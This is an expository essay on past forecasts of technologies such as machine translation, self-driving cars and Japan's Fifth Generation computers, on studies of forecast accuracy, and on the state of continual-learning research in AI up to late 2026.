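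In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, published papers showed that a neural network with no search could match a leading Go program that used search. A natural next step was to combine the two. The papers gave no date, and readers would have had to guess how much effort DeepMind would put into the problem, but they did give evidence that stronger programs were possible. Rémi Coulom, who spoke seven months before the papers appeared, and Lee Sedol, who could study the AlphaGo paper and the games against Fan Hui, both expected humans to stay ahead for longer than they did.

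## Capabilities that arrived late or not as promised

Machine translation, self-driving cars and Japan's Fifth Generation computers all had promoters who knew the work well but expected success years or decades too early. Like the early successes, these failures are famous cases, so they can't show how often such forecasts go wrong. They do show how a forecast can fail despite real progress. Continual learning has also had several earlier periods of attention.

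### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed them in English almost at once. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported in the New York Times that the people behind the machine expected quick, accurate and easy translation within a few years, particularly of technical texts. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told another newspaper that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well translate important subjects in several languages.

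The Georgetown-IBM translation system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how it handled the Russian stem *ugl-*, which can begin the word for "coal" or the word for "angle". The computer stored both English words and used the ending that followed the stem to choose between them. Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". The rules covered only neighbouring items and allowed at most two English equivalents for each entry. The demonstration included no questions and no negative or compound sentences. The sentences on politics, law and other general topics impressed the reporters most, and the team had written dictionary entries specifically for them.

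Plumb mentioned the small vocabulary but added that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the machine could store. Storage turned out not to be the main difficulty. When the Georgetown group got money for a full project in 1956, it studied the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it. Other translation researchers had been dismissive from the start, so a forecaster would have learned more from them than from the front-page coverage. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract funds, which he did.

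Ten years later, the American agencies paying for the research asked a committee, known as ALPAC, to review it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The report printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a test with physics texts, people reading unedited machine translations were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing helped, but Georgetown's edited machine translations took slightly longer to produce than human translations and cost more.

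Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the translations were poor but objects to the committee's comparison of them with the sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which read much better because the team had built the system around them. The committee's report ended most American government funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on it.

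ALPAC's own forecast was good. The committee wrote that the sudden arrival of machine translation could not be ruled out but was very unlikely. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical but called the date "anybody's guess".

Machine translation products were useful well before their translations were good. By 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at two nuclear research laboratories. Google Translate already had about 500 million users in 2016, when Google began to replace its statistical method with a neural network. In the company's tests on simple, isolated sentences, the neural network made about 60% fewer errors. Fluent translation of general text, roughly what Dostert had expected by the late 1950s, had taken about sixty years. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system matched human translators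 on Chinese news. Other researchers then asked professional translators to judge whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions.

### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves. Public forecasts surged about twenty years later. Nissan promised in 2013 to sell several self-driving models by 2020. Ford said in 2016 that it would put cars without steering wheels into a ride service by 2021, but Argo AI, the company it backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022.

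Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In October 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. All three forecasts failed. Musk could see Tesla's internal results, but since 2016 the company had also been charging customers in advance for a "Full Self-Driving" option.

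Google, which ran the leading self-driving car project, was also too optimistic. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2015 Google let a blind man ride alone through Austin, but the project, now called Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the Phoenix area.

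Waymo's service has grown quickly since then. It was operating in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Bloomberg's fleet estimates, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets.

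Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and removed the employee from some cars in January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that cars without an employee had driven 380,000 miles by July. *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (Tesla Mag, 2026) puts the total at 3.1 million by 18 October. In early December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. If it did not, the unsupervised cars would have had to average about 167,000 miles a day after 25 October, when Tesla's counter stood at 3.6 million. That is more than double their rate in the week before that date, but it is possible, because Tesla was adding cars and began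 running them around the clock in November.

Tesla had 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless vehicles on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. That is about 0.16% of the million Musk had forecast for 2020. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver that autumn, while Waymo's cars there need no driver.

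Robotaxis are therefore a working product, and they may already drive as well as people on the streets they serve. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. Tesla reports that its driverless cars have injured nobody, but it counts only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Neither company's cars can drive everywhere an ordinary driver can. Wide use is also some way off. 500,000 rides a week is about 70,000 a day, while Uber handled more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide in 2025.

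### The Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japanese researchers presented a ten-year plan for a fifth-generation computer at an international conference in Tokyo. Japan's trade ministry funded the project, and a new institute, ICOT, began work in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Engineers distinguished the first four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth was meant to reason from stored facts and rules, understand speech and pictures, and converse in ordinary language. The planners also wanted it to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to people.

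The planners had some reason for hope, because around 1970 a program called SHRDLU had discussed a small world of toy blocks in English. They also set a speed target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times what computers then managed. One logical inference is a step such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal.

Japan's plan alarmed other governments, and by 1983 the United States and Britain had announced large programmes of their own. These were partly responses to the Japanese plan, so they were not independent evidence that intelligent machines were near.

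By 1992 Japan had spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million. ICOT had built machines with up to 512 parallel processors, a programming language for them and experimental programs for tasks such as legal reasoning. Its engineers reported more than 100 million inferences a second, which met the lower end of the speed target. But the machines could not hold an ordinary conversation or translate as the planners had hoped. Companies had little use for the technology because conventional computers had become fast and cheap. The government offered the software free to anyone.

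A forecaster who followed only the speed target would have thought the project was on schedule. The target measured how fast a computer could follow rules, but nobody could write enough rules to cover ordinary conversation. ChatGPT brought fluent conversation to a wide public in November 2022, thirty years after the project ended, using a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. Work on continual learning could go wrong in the same way if researchers met a target for reducing forgetting that had little to do with learning a job.

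### Earlier waves of continual learning

Researchers looked for ways to reduce catastrophic forgetting throughout the 1990s, after McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with sums. The simplest was rehearsal, which means continuing to train the network on old examples along with the new ones. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a version for when the old examples are no longer available. His method feeds random inputs to the trained network, records its outputs and mixes these pairs into later training, which helps preserve the network's earlier behaviour.

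The same year, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the brain avoids the problem by having two memory systems. The hippocampus records events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Researchers working on forgetting claimed to have explained or reduced it, and in small networks they had. But rehearsing everything a network has learned takes longer as it learns more, and remembering old tasks does not in itself make new ones easier to learn.

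Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell were working on that second problem. Their 1995 paper "Lifelong robot learning" described a robot that faces many tasks over its life and uses what it learned from the early ones to learn the later ones from fewer examples. The robot first learned to predict the effects of its own actions, such as how its sensor readings would change as it moved, and then used those predictions in each new task. This reduced the practice needed, but the tasks were few and closely related, and the researchers chose them and told the robot when one ended and the next began. In 2010, Mitchell's group launched a program that read the web continuously for years and added facts to a database.

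The next wave began in December 2016, when researchers at DeepMind published "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks". Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to an old task and makes the important ones harder to change. While learning a new task B, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is that weight's estimated importance, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

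The researchers trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, and it could still play several of them at the end, though it did worse overall than ten separate networks. The shortfall was larger in a simpler 2019 test, in which Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network using elastic weight consolidation got nearly every answer right when it was told which pair a digit came from. When it had to choose among all ten digits, it got about 20% right, the same score as a network that could recognise only the last pair.

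In 2017 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. Its aim was to build systems that would keep learning while in use, apply old skills to new situations and forget nothing important. The programme funded about thirty groups, which produced new methods and ways to measure them. In 2022 a large group of researchers, many of them from the programme, published a review in which they still described such machines as a goal.

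*Too early for continual learning*, an undated essay from around the end of this wave by a former intern at Facebook's AI laboratory, suggests a reason for the slow progress. Networks with a separate memory had been popular a few years earlier, and the writer thinks they may have fallen out of favour because the standard tests did not require memory. Continual learning was in a similar position, since its own tests were somewhat contrived and a model could get excellent results on the best-known AI benchmarks without learning anything after training. The writer predicts that the subject will re-emerge once capable deep learning agents exist.

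The prediction came true in 2025, when Patel complained about continual learning after trying to give language models real work. The essay predicted that discussion would return without assuming that a solution was near, so capable agents can by themselves explain much of the surge. Such agents also give companies a commercial reason to work on the problem and researchers more realistic tests, so this wave may achieve more than the earlier ones.

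Research continued between the waves of public discussion. A reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, the *‘continual learning’ directory*, has 15 entries from 2022, 18 from 2024 and 13 from 2025. The list is one person's collection and includes papers on neighbouring subjects, so it can't measure the whole field. But it gives no sign of a sudden rise in research in 2025, when public discussion took off.

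### What the late cases share

The table lists the main forecasts and when each stage arrived.

| Capability | Forecast | First demonstration | Working product | Human-level performance | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1954: three to five years | 1954, with 250 dictionary entries | 1960s, as rough drafts | Claimed in 2018, disputed | By 2016 |
| Self-driving cars | 2015: about two years | 2015, one passenger alone | 2020, in the Phoenix area | Perhaps, in limited areas | Not by late 2026 |
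| Conversing computers | 1981: ten years | About 1970, on toy blocks | 2022 | Disputed | 2023 |
| Continual learning | No well-known date before 2025 | 1990s, in small networks | Only with saved notes | Not by late 2026 | Only with saved notes |

Each case had an impressive early demonstration on a narrow task, which made the remaining work look like more of the same. The 1954 translation system needed more than extra words, because each new word can change the meaning of others, and the rules that chose between "coal" and "angle" did not work on ordinary text. John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, wrote that small experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive". The tests with handwritten digits deserve the same caution, because a method that keeps ten digits apart may not do so for a thousand workplace habits.

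Most of the later work on self-driving cars went into rare situations. According to Kothari, Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. A situation that comes up once in a million miles would have appeared only about ten times in that decade, and there are many such situations. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles must become a thousand times more reliable to need it only once every million, even though it already seems nearly finished to a passenger. If engineers halved the failure rate every year, that would take ten years. For an AI assistant that learns as it works, the rare cases might include a rule it uses only once a year, or a customer who deliberately teaches it something false.

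The definition of success also tended to become stricter. In 1995 a car that only steered itself was remarkable, but people now expect a self-driving car to work with nobody in the driver's seat. Translation researchers moved from single sentences to whole documents, and continual-learning researchers stopped telling the network which task it was doing. These stricter tests were closer to what users had wanted all along, though sceptics can abuse the process by raising the standard after every success. Sellers often loosen the definition instead. Tesla's option for private cars, now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is much less than Musk promised in 2016.

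### Whether AI now moves too fast for these precedents

One could object that these cases date from a time when AI advanced more slowly. Scores on the hardest part of the FrontierMath test went from very low to nearly perfect in fourteen months, and machine translation in the 1950s never improved that fast. Products also follow research more quickly now. The first strong results with neural translation came out in 2014, and Google was using the method two years later.

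Musk made his failed forecasts about self-driving cars while deep learning was advancing rapidly. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three months after the first one. In July 2025 he said Tesla's self-driving service would probably reach half the American population by the end of that year, but in November 2026 it was running around the clock in eight cities. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years, but its cars already worked when that growth began. Its growth shows how fast a finished product can spread, and is weak evidence of how long an unfinished one will take to complete.

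Continual learning is easier to release early than self-driving because its mistakes are less dangerous. An assistant that forgets a rule about returned goods won't physically injure anyone, so a company can release a flawed version, as Patel expects, and improve it. Reaching human-level performance is harder to speed up, because testing whether a model retains information for five months takes five months, unless developers can simulate the work convincingly.

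By a rough calculation, research on continual learning would have to move eighteen times as fast as its past average for even odds of human-level performance within two years. A common rule of thumb puts the probability of solving a problem within the next s years at s/(t + s), if all one knows is that it has been open for t years. In 2025, continual learning had been open for 36 years, counting from the 1989 experiment, so the rule gives 2/38, or about 5%. If research now moves five times as fast as its past average, the next two years count as ten and the probability is 10/46, or about 22%. At ten times the speed, it is 36%.

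The next two years might see as much work on the problem as all the years since 1989, because far more people and computing power are available than in the 1990s. A factor of eighteen is therefore not absurd if one counts effort instead of years, but effort does not turn into results at a fixed rate. General Motors, for example, spent more than $10 billion on its Cruise robotaxis before it stopped funding them in December 2024.

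## What large samples of forecasts and hype show

A collection of famous mistakes, such as Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years and Elon Musk's of two, leaves out ordinary successes and less memorable failures. Finding out how often forecasts come true requires collecting many of them by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, then scoring them all.

Researchers have checked large samples of forecasts against outcomes several times since the 1970s. The success rates in the main studies range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as success.

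### Forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of AI with roughly human abilities, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. The data gave some support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that the researchers classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and most of those had put AI a similar number of years ahead.

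The paper's finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's also rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong then compared predictors by type, 54% of predictions from people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

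This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Both biases probably affect continual learning too, since few people devote a career to a problem they think is hopeless. The collection also can't provide a success rate, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012 and every prediction had either failed or not yet reached its date.

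Surveys avoid the publication bias, but their answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They also report that rewording such a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved between the two surveys.

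Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, and recent ones have expected high scores too late. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier evaluation of 2022 forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad had also suggested underestimation. People can expect human-level AI too early and high test scores too late without contradicting themselves, because a high score is closer to a first demonstration than human-level AI is.

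Forecasters who rely on measurements have little data to work with. One popular method is to plot the length of the tasks a model can complete against the computing power used to train it, then extend the trend. In his August 2026 audit of 62 systems, Costa found public figures for both quantities for only seven. Companies had mostly stopped disclosing computing power for their closed models, and METR's task measurements covered none of the open ones. Seven data points are a weak basis for predicting when a capability will arrive, though Costa examined only the evidence behind forecasts, not whether they came true.

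### Forecasts of other technologies

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included pervasive business use of computers, which happened, and human hibernation, which didn't. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge them all. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity), and that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This standard was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges rated it 2 ("okay") and the eighth rated it 3 ("not yet").

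About 45% of the forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of such estimates. They also gave a separate list of less likely innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or about 83%. Muehlhauser infers from this that they put every item on the main list above 83%, which would make them hugely overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was good or bad for the time. Many of the forecasts were also vague.

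Forecasts about computers and communication did much better than the rest, at about 80%. Albright attributes this to steady trends already present in computing in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling, which a forecaster could extend. Such trends help predict continual learning only if the solution depends on cheaper computing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, meaning a lot of work and money, from progress by insight. People estimate grind fairly well, as when they announce a video game's release date. But proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, requires insight, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will do it.

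Nathan Lambert expects longer context windows and bigger models to be enough for continual learning. If he is right, it mostly needs incremental work, and the 80% is the relevant figure. Andrej Karpathy thinks it needs several big papers that nobody has written. In that case it is closer to the Riemann hypothesis, and we can't use trends in computing costs to predict when it will arrive.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much higher success rate than Albright's 45%. It assessed 81 forecasts about 2020 that five writers made in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, counting one as entirely true if any country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies such as sensors and 0.65 for weapons,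 vehicles and armour.

Several things pushed the score up. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and removed qualifications such as "if research goes well". The list also contains opposite forecasts about electromagnetic guns, so one of them was likely to be right. Major weapons take about two decades to develop, so some of the systems predicted for 2020 may already have been under way. The researchers also didn't count technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation.

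Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, asked the harder question of whether events happened when forecasters said they would. According to Kott and Perconti, a successful forecast could miss by at most 30% of the time between when it was made and the date it predicted. A forecast made in 2010 for 2020 succeeded if the event came between 2017 and 2023, while a forecast for two years ahead had to be right to within about seven months. By this standard, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Some of the failed forecasts were about events that did happen, but too early or too late to count.

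Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods such as trend lines predicted dates better. Sholto Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 may therefore have deserved more trust about the solution than about the year. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, so adding a few years to every forecast is not a sound general rule.

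Earlier and smaller studies give a similar range. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, report that 15 of 17 medical forecasts from 2001 were "close to correct or directionally correct" in 2017. That standard is generous, and the panel did not predict three breakthroughs that had happened by then.

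None of these studies looked closely at whether a particular advance will happen within a year or two, which is the question that matters most here. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI models as the forecasters in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked six models about them, including whether a described result would appear by a given date. Some descriptions were altered versions that had not come true. On advances after their training data ended, no model got more than 53% of these date questions right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

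The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. But the researchers asked for dates only for advances that had happened, so the results were less likely to reveal predictions that were too early or predictions of advances that never came. The same selection makes it look as if everyone underestimated famous breakthroughs. The study didn't test human forecasters on the same questions, so people may do better.

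### Whether attention comes before arrival

The best-known theory of attention to technology is the hype cycle, a curve that the advisory firm Gartner has published since 1995. In Gartner's account, expectations rise steeply to a peak after a technology first attracts notice, collapse, and then recover slowly as companies learn what the technology is good for. If that is right, a surge in discussion predicts disappointment in the next few years and wide use only later.

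Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer argued in 2010 that Gartner's hype cycle curve joins two different quantities, people's excitement in the early peak and the technology's maturity in the later rise. In 2016 Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies. The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the slump never recovered. Such counts depend on someone's judgement of when excitement peaked, but if about four in five technologies don't follow the pattern, it can't reliably predict what will happen after a surge of excitement.

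Press coverage does not always follow research and patents in a fixed order. In 2003, the forecaster Joseph Martino described a sequence in which basic science papers rise first, then engineering papers, then patents, then newspaper articles. If this sequence held, a rise in press coverage would be a useful sign that products were near. But machine translation made the front pages in 1954, before most of the research had happened, and newspapers overlooked the Wright brothers for years after they had flown. Continual learning also fits badly, since decades of papers produced little coverage until Patel complained that the capability was missing.

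Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, comes closer to testing whether attention predicts success. In each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named ten technologies that it expected to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Funk dropped seven of the 40 as too vague and looked up sales for the other 33, mostly for 2015. Four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had less than $100 million. He also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never picked, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets.

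Funk blames the editors' reliance on university scientists and a habit of judging technologies by how easily they come to mind, which makes people optimistic about whatever their colleagues and the press regularly discuss. His measure has problems too, because sales measure how widely a technology is used, not whether it works. Natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, was on the magazine's 2001 list but had sales of only $1–5 billion when Funk checked. ChatGPT came out 21 years after the list. Funk found the eight missed successes by searching the business press, so there may have been more.

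The study shows why a likelihood ratio for attention is hard to measure. The magazine picked four of the twelve big successes that Funk counted, or a third. The ratio compares that share with the share of other technologies it picked, which is unknown because nobody recorded how many candidates the editors had. If they had 100, they picked 29 of the 88 that did not become big successes, also about a third. The ratio is then 1, and being picked was no evidence of future success. If they had 300, they picked 29 of 288, or about 10%, and the ratio is 3.3.

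### How often new methods appear

If continual learning needs a new method, the timing of past advances in AI offers one way to estimate the wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists the advances that led to today's language models. The most recent are deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He argues that even if AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer, it may come soon. Because the transformer is nine years old, he estimates a median wait of nine years for its successor, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, he estimates a 25% chance within about five years.

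This is the rule of thumb from the previous section, s/(t + s), with t measured from the last breakthrough. It gives a 2/11, or 18%, chance that something as important as the transformer will appear within two years, and a 2/18, or 11%, chance for something as important as deep learning. Alexander expects faster progress because the number of researchers has grown so much and AI systems may soon add to it.

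He chose the list in hindsight, picking entries because they led to language models. In 2017 few people could have known that the transformer belonged on it. The answer also depends heavily on which entry the wait is counted from. If continual learning needs only an advance the size of step-by-step reasoning, the last one was two years ago and the rule gives 50%. The wait may also have ended already, if the next great method is in a paper that nobody has recognised yet.

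Even if the 18% figure were reliable, it would apply to new methods in general. The next big advance in AI might make models cheaper or better at handling video and do nothing for continual learning. The chance of a new method that solves continual learning is therefore probably lower than 18%, although continual learning could also arrive without a new method.

Alexander adds that companies will not risk much on new methods while bigger language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects a few confused months in which companies try the proposals that already exist. A surge of interest in alternatives might then mean that the old approach had stalled, and a solution could follow quickly if one of the proposals worked. In 2026, however, companies were discussing continual learning while their models were still improving fast.

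AI Impacts examined 38 historical measures of technological progress for sudden jumps, the kind of change some people expect with continual learning. It found ten events that each advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, did this for explosive power per kilogram. Such jumps are uncommon, and the rate for a randomly chosen technology is probably lower than in this sample, because the researchers searched partly where they had reason to expect jumps. A jump is also much less likely in a particular two-year period than at some point in a technology's history.

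### The prior and the likelihood ratio

Past forecasts can give a rough prior for a technology that people are already predicting. If a share p of the technologies arrived within T years, and each had the same chance of arriving every year until it arrived, the chance of arrival in any two years is 1 − (1 − p)^(2/T). The table applies this formula to the studies that give both a share and a period, treating the average military score as a share.

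| Forecasts | Share that arrived | Period | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, all fields | 45% | 33 years | 4% |
| Albright, computers and communication | 80% | 33 years | 9% |
| Kott and Perconti, all technologies | 76% | about 25 years | 11% |
| Kott and Perconti, information technologies | 87% | about 25 years | 15% |
| Funk, sales above $10 billion | 12% | about 12 years | 2% |

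The 10% prior used in the earlier examples is towards the top of this range. It seems reasonable for a working product in a field where computing costs keep falling, but too high for wide use, where Funk's 2% is the only figure. None of the studies measured human-level performance. The table also assumes a constant yearly chance, but easy technologies tend to arrive early, so one that people have failed to build for decades probably has a lower chance than the table gives. The experts' recent underestimates of AI test scores are a reason to adjust upwards, at least for a first demonstration.

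Estimates of a surge's likelihood ratio are still mostly guesswork. Every collection of forecasts begins with technologies that someone was already discussing, so it can't show whether heavily discussed technologies arrived sooner than others. To find out, a researcher would have to list all the open problems in a field in, say, 2010, count the papers and articles about each one every year, and record which were solved and when. Funk's study suggests that the ratio could be 1 and that 3 is not absurd, but it used technologies that a few magazine editors picked once a year, which is not much like a surge.

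These studies cover published forecasts and magazine picks, but not complaints such as Patel's, anonymous rumours, laboratories that stop publishing, or partial results. A scored collection of partial results would be especially useful for continual learning, where new methods appear every month and it is still unclear how often a method that works on a small test goes on to work in a product.

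## How far continual learning had come by the end of 2026

Researchers worked on continual learning in two main ways in 2026. Some designed models that change part of their own weights during use. Others left the weights frozen and improved the notes the system saves and later rereads. By early December the second approach was in everyday products, while the first existed mainly in research papers.

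### A memory network that learns from surprise

The best-known recent work on weights that change during use comes from a group at Google Research. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a language model with a separate neural network attached as its memory. The main model has fixed weights and attends to only a limited stretch of text at a time. The memory network keeps training while the model reads, storing earlier material in its own weights.

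How much the memory changes depends on how surprising each input is. The model turns the input into a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to remember. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key. If the prediction is poor, the error usually has a steep gradient, meaning that a small change in the memory's weights would reduce the error a lot. The researchers use this gradient as their measure of surprise, and update the memory in two steps:

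Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − βₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here M is the memory's weights, x is the input and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error. β sets how strongly a new surprise changes the weights, η sets how much of the last change carries over, and α sets how fast old contents fade.

Suppose the memory has a single weight, currently 2, and should have predicted 5. With a squared error, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. If β is 0.1 and nothing fades or carries over, S is 0.6 and the weight rises to 2.6. If the next input is no surprise, its gradient is zero, but with η at 0.5, half of the previous change carries over and the weight still rises, to 2.9. The researchers added this carry-over because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising inputs, and the memory would miss important material that followed. They compare it with the way a surprising moment holds people's attention long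 enough for them to remember the whole episode.

*Decision Titan* (2026) explains that the model learns how to set these quantities during its ordinary training. Developers therefore train it in advance to memorise well when it is later in use.

The Google group reports that Titans can handle more than two million tokens and beats ordinary transformers with the same context window. One of the main tests, finding a fact planted in a very long text, requires recall but not a new skill. The language models in these experiments had at most 760 million weights, far fewer than leading products. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper was difficult to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear.

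To count as continual learning, Titans would also need to keep what it learns between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that training a model while it is in use contributes to continual learning when the useful changes last into later interactions. A Titans memory might hold the sales manager's rule about returned goods through a long session on Monday, but it would help on Tuesday only if the software saved her version of the memory network and loaded it again.

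### Layers that learn at different speeds

The group's later paper, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), deals more directly with lasting change. It observes that an ordinary transformer has only two speeds of learning. The attention mechanism responds to every new piece of text but keeps nothing once the text is gone. The other main layers, which store what the model learned in training, don't change after release. The paper describes attention as having an update frequency of infinity and these other layers as having a frequency of zero.

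Their model, Hope, fills in the range between with some layers that update often and others that update rarely. As an illustration, a fast layer might change every few sentences, a slower one every few hundred pages, and a third once in a whole library. The fast layer would learn the rule about returns almost at once but might lose it when the conversation moved on to travel expenses. If a slower layer had learned some of the rule by then, the fast layer could partly recover it. Hope also has a component that learns its own update rule, whereas most models use one that their developers chose.

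The researchers tested Hope on learning a new language, sorting items into categories that were introduced in stages, and answering questions about a new collection of documents. They call the results promising. Their language-modelling experiments used models of up to about 1.3 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well in a model as large as the leading ones.

The researchers say the brain first stabilises a new memory during or soon after learning, and later replays and reorganises it, partly in sleep. They designed Hope to imitate only the first stage, although they think the second is at least as important.

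Bing Liu, the textbook author who listed what human-level learning would require, objects that Nested Learning only reduces forgetting. Hope's self-modifying component arguably goes further, since it concerns how the model learns as well as what it keeps. But the tests support his objection, because researchers chose what Hope should learn and supplied the material. Liu wants a system that gathers its own training data and works out what problem it faces, as a new employee has to do.

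### What personal weights would cost

A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 200 gigabytes. Storing a separate set of weights for each of ten million users would take up two billion gigabytes.

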